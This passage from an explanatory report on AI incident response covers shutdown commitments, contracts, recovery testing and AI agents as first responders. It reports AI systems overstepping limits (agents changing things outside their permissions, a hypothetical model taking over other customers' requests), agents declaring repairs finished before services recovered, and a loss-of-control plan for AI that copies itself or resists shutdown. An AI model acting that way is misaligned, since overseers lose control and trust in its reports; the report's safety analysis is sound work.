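|---|---|
| Investigating the incident | 30–43% |
| Reporting the incident | 29–42% |
| Any action by courts, police, regulators or legislators | 34–45% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation, or limits on sales | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

Investigation was the most common response in all three collections. About a fifth to a quarter of the classified entries mention a restriction or withdrawal. Including the entries in which the model found no response lowers the share to between 14% and 18%, although some of those articles may not describe an AI incident. Full withdrawals must be rarer, because the category also covers smaller changes, such as ChatGPT's reminders to take breaks.

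The press is more likely to report a lawsuit than a quiet rollback, so these figures probably understate what engineers do. They could also overstate it, because Popchanovska and colleagues counted announcements as well as completed actions. The news site CNET told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, and by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. The labels are also somewhat subjective. Two people who labelled the same 300 entries agreed on only 66% of the labels that either had used, and the model's labels matched each person's slightly more often than the two people's labels matched each other.

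The study didn't track outcomes, so it doesn't show which responses work. It does suggest that a developer should expect outside parties to act during its recovery. In 2023, after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service that spring while the investigation continued. A developer that can switch off its service in one country without affecting the others can comply with such an order much more easily.

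### Committing to a shutdown in advance

Developers face commercial pressure to keep a model running, because withdrawing it loses revenue and customers may leave for a competitor or sue. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, but few products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to act once a model is part of many other products. During an incident, the commercial loss from a shutdown is certain and visible, while the harm from carrying on may never happen. A company that commits to a shutdown rule beforehand makes the decision when no sales are at stake, and its staff can act without waiting for an executive who may be asleep.

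The main objection is that users would bear much of the harm. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. The average of $50 an hour in the earlier example could include a clothing shop that loses nothing and a crisis line that can't answer a suicidal caller. Automatic triggers are also sometimes wrong, and people can set them off on purpose. If a program suspends the service when 3% of answers get bad marks, a group of hostile users could force a suspension by marking good answers as bad.

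Competition also weakens the argument for shutdown. If customers move to a rival's equally dangerous model, the shutdown protects few people. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed both allowed for this by letting the company take competitors' safeguards into account. Such a clause is understandable, but it lets the company get out of its commitment under the pressure that the commitment was supposed to resist.

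How far a developer commits to an automatic shutdown should depend on the size of the harm it would prevent. Suppose a program shuts down a model with 5,000 customers for four hours whenever its trigger fires, and each shutdown costs those customers $1 million in total. If the trigger fires wrongly twice a year and correctly once every two years, only one shutdown in five is justified, so the rule is worth its cost only if each justified shutdown prevents more than $5 million of harm. Four hours of mistaken refunds come to $48,000, which is far too little to justify the rule, but the harm from helping somebody make a pathogen could easily exceed $5 million.

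For most faults, then, a developer does better to commit to a narrow, temporary restriction that a program can apply on modest evidence, and to name a person who must decide on anything larger by a fixed deadline. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest a low threshold for output filters and a high one for shutdown. They also point to factories where any line worker can stop production by pulling a cord. A developer could likewise let several people suspend a model, so that one manager worried about sales can't prevent it.

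### What contracts can and can't do

Developers can write contracts that remove some of the obstacles to restricting a model later. Many service contracts promise a minimum level of availability. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, so a four-hour safety shutdown would break it for all 5,000 customers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for safety shutdowns, because otherwise the developer has a financial reason to bring back a dangerous model early. They also recommend agreeing on refunds and credits in advance.

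The contract can require customers to keep a fallback as well, especially where an interruption could hurt somebody. It can also set the order in which the developer warns them, starting with those whose users are at risk. If another company hosts the model, its contract with the developer should require it to apply restrictions when the developer asks. Otherwise that company may keep selling a model the developer has withdrawn.

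O'Brien and colleagues point out that a customer may sign the clause and still have an inadequate backup. The retailer's clerks, for example, can handle only twenty refunds an hour, regardless of its contract. Many customers' fallbacks can also fail at once. If hundreds of customers switch to the same rival model in the same hour, the rival may run out of capacity, as Waymo's remote assistants did in the San Francisco blackout. Customers also can't count on getting an older version from the same developer. In the hypothetical case of the model that took over other customers' requests, the company refused to bring back earlier versions until it had tested them for the same behaviour.

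The retailer should therefore negotiate for things that its staff can use during an incident:

- notice of every model update, including small ones, so that an engineer can retest the triggers;
- access to the previous version for some weeks after an update;
- a telephone number that somebody answers at night;
- the right to have the developer block payments by the model without cutting off its other work.

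The last of these would have been the least disruptive way for the retailer to recover from the faulty update, because its agent could have kept reading and queuing requests.

### Models that nobody can recall

All of these measures depend on customers reaching the model through the developer's service. Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Each user has a complete copy and can run it without the developer's permission. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anybody install it or delete the old one. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Developers face the same problem if somebody steals or leaks the weights.

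Running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, most of which belongs to cloud companies. These companies could still refuse to host a dangerous model if they knew about it, but they couldn't do anything about a small model on somebody's own machine. A release can also create work for other developers. In another of the hypothetical cases, people use a leaked model to find prompts that get past the filters on a competitor's more capable model, and the competitor has to withdraw its model from everyone.

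Open weights give a deployer an advantage in recovery, because no developer can withdraw the model overnight or change it without warning. A downloaded model could also be the retailer's fallback when its usual supplier shuts down. But the retailer then has to find and repair faults itself, and no developer will be watching for patterns across thousands of customers. O'Brien and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to give outsiders more than superficial access to a model, but suggest looking for ways to do so without releasing the weights. A developer should settle that question before release, because it can't take the weights back afterwards.

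### If the developer loses control

A system could in theory end up beyond its developer's control in a more serious way, by copying itself to other computers or by resisting attempts to stop it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a plan for cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. It has three stages:

1. Containment: people or programs cut off what the system needs in order to operate, starting with particular computers and going as far as networks or electricity. The system may survive this stage as long as it can't act freely.
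2. Threat neutralisation: they remove the source of the danger while the containment is still in place.
3. Recovery: they restore services and institutions, and repair the damage done by the containment as well as by the AI.

The second stage is easy to skip because the harm has stopped and people want their networks back. If a copy of the system is still hidden on a device, it could start up again as soon as the connection returns.

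Gruetzemacher recommends different containment measures for accidents and for systems that actively resist being contained. An accident, such as many agents reacting to each other faster than people can follow, calls for circuit breakers like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. These breakers act automatically, can be reset quickly, and should leave the system disconnected if they fail. Against a system that resists, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. Automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for the largest shutdowns, such as cutting off a national power supply, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

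The proposed threshold for each level of containment is roughly the damage the containment would do. This is close to the decision rule for a single agent, but it leaves out uncertainty. If officials think there is a one in ten chance that the threat is real, they should act only if a real threat would do at least ten times as much harm as the containment. They should also count only the harm still to come, since containment can't prevent what has already happened, and waiting until the damage reaches the threshold could mean acting too late.

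The plan is theoretical, and it doesn't cover how to detect such an incident or confirm that it is real. Its advice on restarting is more widely useful. After a circuit breaker trips, Gruetzemacher would restart systems in a restricted "safe mode" and keep them there until tests confirmed that the threat was gone.

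## Testing the plan, restarting the system and revising the rules

Parts of the retailer's plan can stop working without anyone noticing. A clerk's password expires, an engineer changes her phone number, or the bank renames a field that the payment program reads. The retailer can look for such problems with five kinds of test:

| Test | In the refund case | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
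|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | The supervisor, an engineer and the head of payments talk through a faulty database update at 2 a.m. | Missing phone numbers; steps that each person expects somebody else to take | How long the steps take, or whether the block works |
| Staff drill | One night, without warning, the payments analyst plants refunds with the wrong names, all going to dummy accounts | How soon the supervisor notices and what she does | How she would cope after hours of real trouble |
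| Injected fault | An engineer attaches one order in ten to the wrong account in a copy of the system | Whether the trigger, the block and the repair work together | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Replay | The engineer runs the records of an old incident through the current monitor | Whether the monitor would catch it now, and how soon | What would have happened after a different response |
| Fallback trial | The clerks take over every refund for a four-hour shift | Their real pace, and whether they can still log in | Whether they could keep going for days |

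The table-top exercise is the least disruptive test, so the retailer should start there and fix any problems it finds before waking anyone for a drill. The fallback trial is the most disruptive. If the clerks process twenty refunds an hour, 160 customers will be waiting after four hours, and the clerks and the agent will need another four hours to clear the queue. A one-hour trial would be less disruptive, but it would end before the clerks got tired or the waiting customers began to phone.

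### Breaking a copy on purpose

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty communication between AI agents, points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Engineers therefore cause them deliberately. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering, the practice of causing failures in live systems to see whether they cope, to Netflix's Simian Army. A video service can risk losing a server for a few minutes, but the retailer should run any test that moves money on a copy of its system, to avoid paying strangers.

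The engineer also has to decide how long the fault lasts. In the test system of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a program intercepts the agent's first call to a chosen tool, and a separate setting controls whether later calls fail too. The retailer's payment program should try again if the bank's name service fails once, but hold all refunds if the service stays down for ten minutes. A test with one short failure would not trigger the second rule.

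Injected faults should also resemble real ones. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue of 700 faults and used it to test AI agents that keep online services running. Their faulty code changes had to pass the service's usual tests, as real bugs sometimes do. They added a fault only after confirming that it caused the intended failure and that the system recovered when they removed it. Without that check, an engineer may conclude that the recovery plan handled a fault that never took effect.

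Even a good catalogue covers only the faults that somebody has recorded. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its faults on public reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, and people report some faults more readily than others. The paper therefore recommends treating the results as a stress test rather than a certificate.

### What to record

Four measurements are enough for most tests:

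- time to notice, from the start of the fault until a person or program reports it;
- time to act, from that report until the harm stops, which may be some time after somebody presses the button;
- wrong actions, meaning steps that the plan forbids or that affect parts of the system the fault hadn't touched;
- work lost, such as delayed refunds and overwritten records.

Tian and colleagues used similar measurements and also ran each set of faults with nobody responding. The retailer should do this on its copy, because a response can do more harm than the fault.

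Median detection times can look better than they should because they leave out missed faults. If the supervisor notices the planted refunds after five, eight and ten minutes in three drills and misses them in two others, the median recorded time is eight minutes, which doesn't reflect the two misses. The same problem produces an odd result in Tian and colleagues' data, where one agent took a median of 200 seconds to detect faults but only 68 to locate their causes. It located fewer faults than it detected, so the two medians cover different faults. The retailer should report the number of misses next to every median.

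### Conditions for return to service

A system may not be ready to return to service even after a correct repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents an hour to repair business software while simulated customers kept using it. Ten combinations of model and software made 3,000 attempts at 20 tasks. To pass, an agent had to leave the service running normally under continued traffic for three minutes. The repair also had to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, with the data intact and no changes outside the agent's permissions.

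In 1,638 attempts, the agent took every step in the reference solution, yet only 966 of these (59%) passed. In 340 of the others, the only problem was that the service hadn't recovered when the agent declared the job finished. Sometimes a backlog was still draining, but more often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records. Agents also spoiled good repairs by making more changes. They passed 70% of the time when they stopped making changes after the full repair, and 53% when they didn't.

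The retailer's conditions for return could look like this:

| Condition | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Cause found or bounded | The engineer has traced the wrong account numbers to the update, or has shown that only orders changed since 2 p.m. are affected and sent those to the clerks |
| Repair tested on the failure | The stray refunds reach the right accounts when the engineer reruns them on a repaired copy, and go astray on an unrepaired one |
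| Repair tested on ordinary work | 300 refunds from before the update still come out right |
| Damage cleared | No order is marked as refunded but unpaid, and the log contains every refund the clerks made |
| Staged return | The agent starts with a few refunds an hour |
| Closer monitoring | The analyst checks a sample every day until the next database update has passed |
| Named approver | The head of payments or her deputy |

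The unrepaired copy is included to check that the test fails when nothing has been repaired. Fu and colleagues did something similar, confirming for each task that a correct repair passed the test and that doing nothing failed it.

The retailer's original rule required only 100 correct test refunds in a row. If one refund in ten still went wrong after the repair, the agent would almost never pass. But if the repair had reduced the error rate to one in 100, the agent would pass 37% of the time. Requiring 300 correct refunds would lower that to 5%.

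Restarting the agent in stages takes longer. After an eight-hour stop, the agent and the clerks can clear the queue of 320 customers in eight hours if the agent restarts at its full speed of eighty refunds an hour. Clearing it takes fifteen hours if the agent pays twenty refunds an hour for two hours, while the analyst checks each one before the money leaves, then forty an hour for four hours, and then eighty. The slower restart gains little if refunds are still going to strangers, because the name check would soon stop an agent at full speed too. The delay is worthwhile for faults that the trigger can't detect. For example, if the agent were paying one customer in ten twice the right amount, the name check would find nothing, and an agent at full speed would make eight such payments an hour.

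The period of closer monitoring should last until the original cause has had a chance to recur. In 782 of the 1,948 failed attempts, the agent made a change that looked sound at first but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger. If the retailer updates its database every Monday, monitoring that ends on Sunday will miss the time when the problem is most likely to return. During the monitoring period, staff should leave the repair alone unless they have to stop the agent again.

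NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook for its AI risk framework, covers the same decisions more generally. It suggests bypassing or deactivating a system when, for example, its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance, or when monitoring detects an approaching danger that staff can't deal with in time. Afterwards, the organisation should preserve the evidence, look for the root cause and review how it handled the stop. NIST also recommends setting criteria for redeployment. If staff can't update a component to meet them, they should retire it but keep it for later examination.

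Retirement is easy to leave out of a plan because people expect the system to come back. The retailer could decide that after two failed restarts, the agent stays off and the head of payments either hires more clerks or returns to an older model. NIST sets no numerical thresholds for such decisions. It describes the playbook as voluntary and is revising the framework behind it.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

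The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for deciding on changes before anyone makes them. The maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can make the listed changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the plan should contain, and the August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

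1. The description of modifications lists each change, the reason for it, how often it will happen and whether software will apply it automatically.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set beforehand, and release the update to users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

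The 2024 edition limits which changes can go into a plan:

| May be suitable for a plan | Generally needs a new application |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data of the same type to improve accuracy | A new intended use |
| Accepting images from another make of scanner | Most changes to the conditions or patients the device is approved for |
| Adapting the device to a subgroup of patients it already covers | Any significant change that the plan doesn't list |
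| | A change to the plan itself |

The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. If an updated model misses a pass mark, the maker must record the failure and must not release the update. It may test again only if the failure turns out to be unrelated to the plan. A maker that departs from its plan risks having the FDA seize the device.

The FDA also wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose a maker tolerates a loss of one percentage point of accuracy at each update. After five updates, the device could be five points less accurate than the original, even though each version was within one point of the one before it. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline.

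The retailer could approve some repairs in the same way. The head of payments might agree in advance to let an engineer correct account numbers at night, provided that each corrected number matches the bank's record, the 300 test refunds are correct, and the engineer changes nothing else. If a test fails, the engineer has to wait for the head of payments.

But the FDA's approach depends on being able to wait. When a medical update fails its test, the old version stays in use and patients are no worse off. In an emergency, the version in use is already doing harm, and the supervisor has to act before testing is finished. The retailer should therefore use the FDA's approach only for repairs and restarts, when the agent is already in a safe state. A medical AI system may have no safe state. If doctors depend on it during an operation, switching it off also needs careful preparation.

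### When to reopen the plan

A plan can become outdated even if nobody edits it. The retailer should review its plan after any of these events:

| Event | Sign that it has happened | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The version number in the agent's log changes, or the same test refunds get different answers | Planted errors, false alarms and written repairs |
| New tools or permissions | The agent's access list no longer matches the inventory of actions | Whether staff can undo each new action |
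| Growth in scale | Hourly requests exceed the number in the last fallback trial | Triggers, clerks and the time needed to clear a queue |
| Fewer staff | A drill call goes unanswered, or a shift has no deputy | Who acts, and the time limits |
| Changed monitor | The number of alarms shifts while the agent's work stays the same, or the hourly dummy refund raises no alarm | The share of planted errors that it catches |

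A new model also changes the value of waiting, because models differ in how often they correct their own errors.

As a business grows, an unchanged trigger can stop the system more often. At 60 refunds an hour, harmless mismatches stop payments about three times a day. If volume doubles to 120 an hour, the same rule of two mismatches an hour will stop payments about eight times a day, and the queue will grow by 100 customers an hour during a stop instead of 40. Waymo's rule that cars should ask for confirmation at dark traffic signals similarly became unworkable as its fleet grew.

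Each revision needs a dated note of what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues reviewed AI companies' safety frameworks and found that without such notes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment. The retailer's next analyst could have the same difficulty if somebody raises the trigger from two mismatches to four without recording whether the bank's data had improved or the supervisor just wanted fewer alarms.

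### AI agents as first responders

Some companies now use AI agents to respond to incidents in their software. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that agents should respond first and call an engineer only when they can't solve a problem. Companies have kept the number of alerts low because each one may wake somebody up, but an agent can examine thousands of weak signals at any hour. Tane also argues that people can't investigate failures as fast as AI agents now produce code. He has a commercial interest in this idea because he is building a company based on it.

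Anthropic uses its model Claude as the first responder when the systems that test and release its software fail. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude produces half of its first analyses within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and in the quickest cases it identifies the cause in under four. Claude usually proposes a fix for an engineer to review and release, although a separate agent can gradually switch new features on or off by itself. Anthropic sells Claude, and its account does not report the share of wrong diagnoses or how long its engineers took before they used Claude.

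Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many problems but worries about the ones they can't fix. An agent can only make repairs if it has permission to change the system. In a complicated incident, it may try several repairs and make matters worse before a person gets involved. The engineer then has to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did, perhaps while the agent is still making changes. Hochstein adds that agents can act in ways people wouldn't expect from a colleague, and he doesn't think better models will make them easier to predict.

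Three tests give an idea of how well agents do. Tian and colleagues report the figure for *SREGym* (2026):

| Test | Conditions | Best result for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| SREGym | One fault at a time | 78.5% of faults fixed |
| Incident-Arena | One incident, with checks that the repair is safe and lasts | 64.3% of attempts passed |
| SRE-Marathon | About sixty overlapping faults in an hour | 2.3% of faults repaired |

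The agents in SRE-Marathon ran on cheaper models than the best ones in Incident-Arena, so the conditions don't explain the whole difference. SRE-Marathon was also unusually harsh. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and the agents could act only in short sessions that began every two minutes. Still, a simple rule-based program with no language model repaired 2.4% of the faults, slightly more than any agent did.

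SRE-Marathon also partly supports Hochstein's concern. In six of the 18 combinations of agent and model, service for users was up to 50% worse than when nobody responded. In two of the six, the difference was about 3% or less, which could be chance. In Incident-Arena, agents changed something outside their permissions in 448 failed attempts. Neither test had people working alongside the agents, so neither shows how hard it is for a person to take over after a failed repair. Human comparisons are rare, but Fu and colleagues cite one test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

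However, the agents in Incident-Arena were quick, taking their first correct step after a median of 3.3 minutes. Whether this speed helps depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. Suppose an agent spends ten minutes on each incident and fixes six in ten, and an engineer, who needs an hour per incident, fixes the rest. If failed attempts do no harm, the average incident takes 10 + 0.4 × 60, or 34 minutes, instead of 60. If they do so much damage that the engineer needs more than 125 minutes, the average incident takes longer than it would without the agent. The average also doesn't show the worst case, which is what concerns Hochstein.

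Tane suggests a trial in which an agent comments on one noisy alert for two weeks and engineers count how often they reach a conclusion that the agent missed. The agent can only read data during the trial, so this is a safe way to begin. But the engineers see its answer first, which may influence theirs, so they should write down their own diagnosis before looking. Two weeks is also too short to judge how an agent handles serious incidents. If these happen once a month on average, about six trials in ten won't include any.

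A retailer that wants a recovery agent could let it read everything, propose repairs and carry out only the reversible actions that the supervisor is already allowed to take. The retailer should also give it the tested repair steps, since Xiao and colleagues' agents repaired more incidents with written steps than without. The program that calls the engineer should do so when the incident opens, rather than after the agent gives up. After one failed repair, a switch that the agent can't reach should remove its permission to make changes, and the agent should leave the engineer a list of everything it changed.
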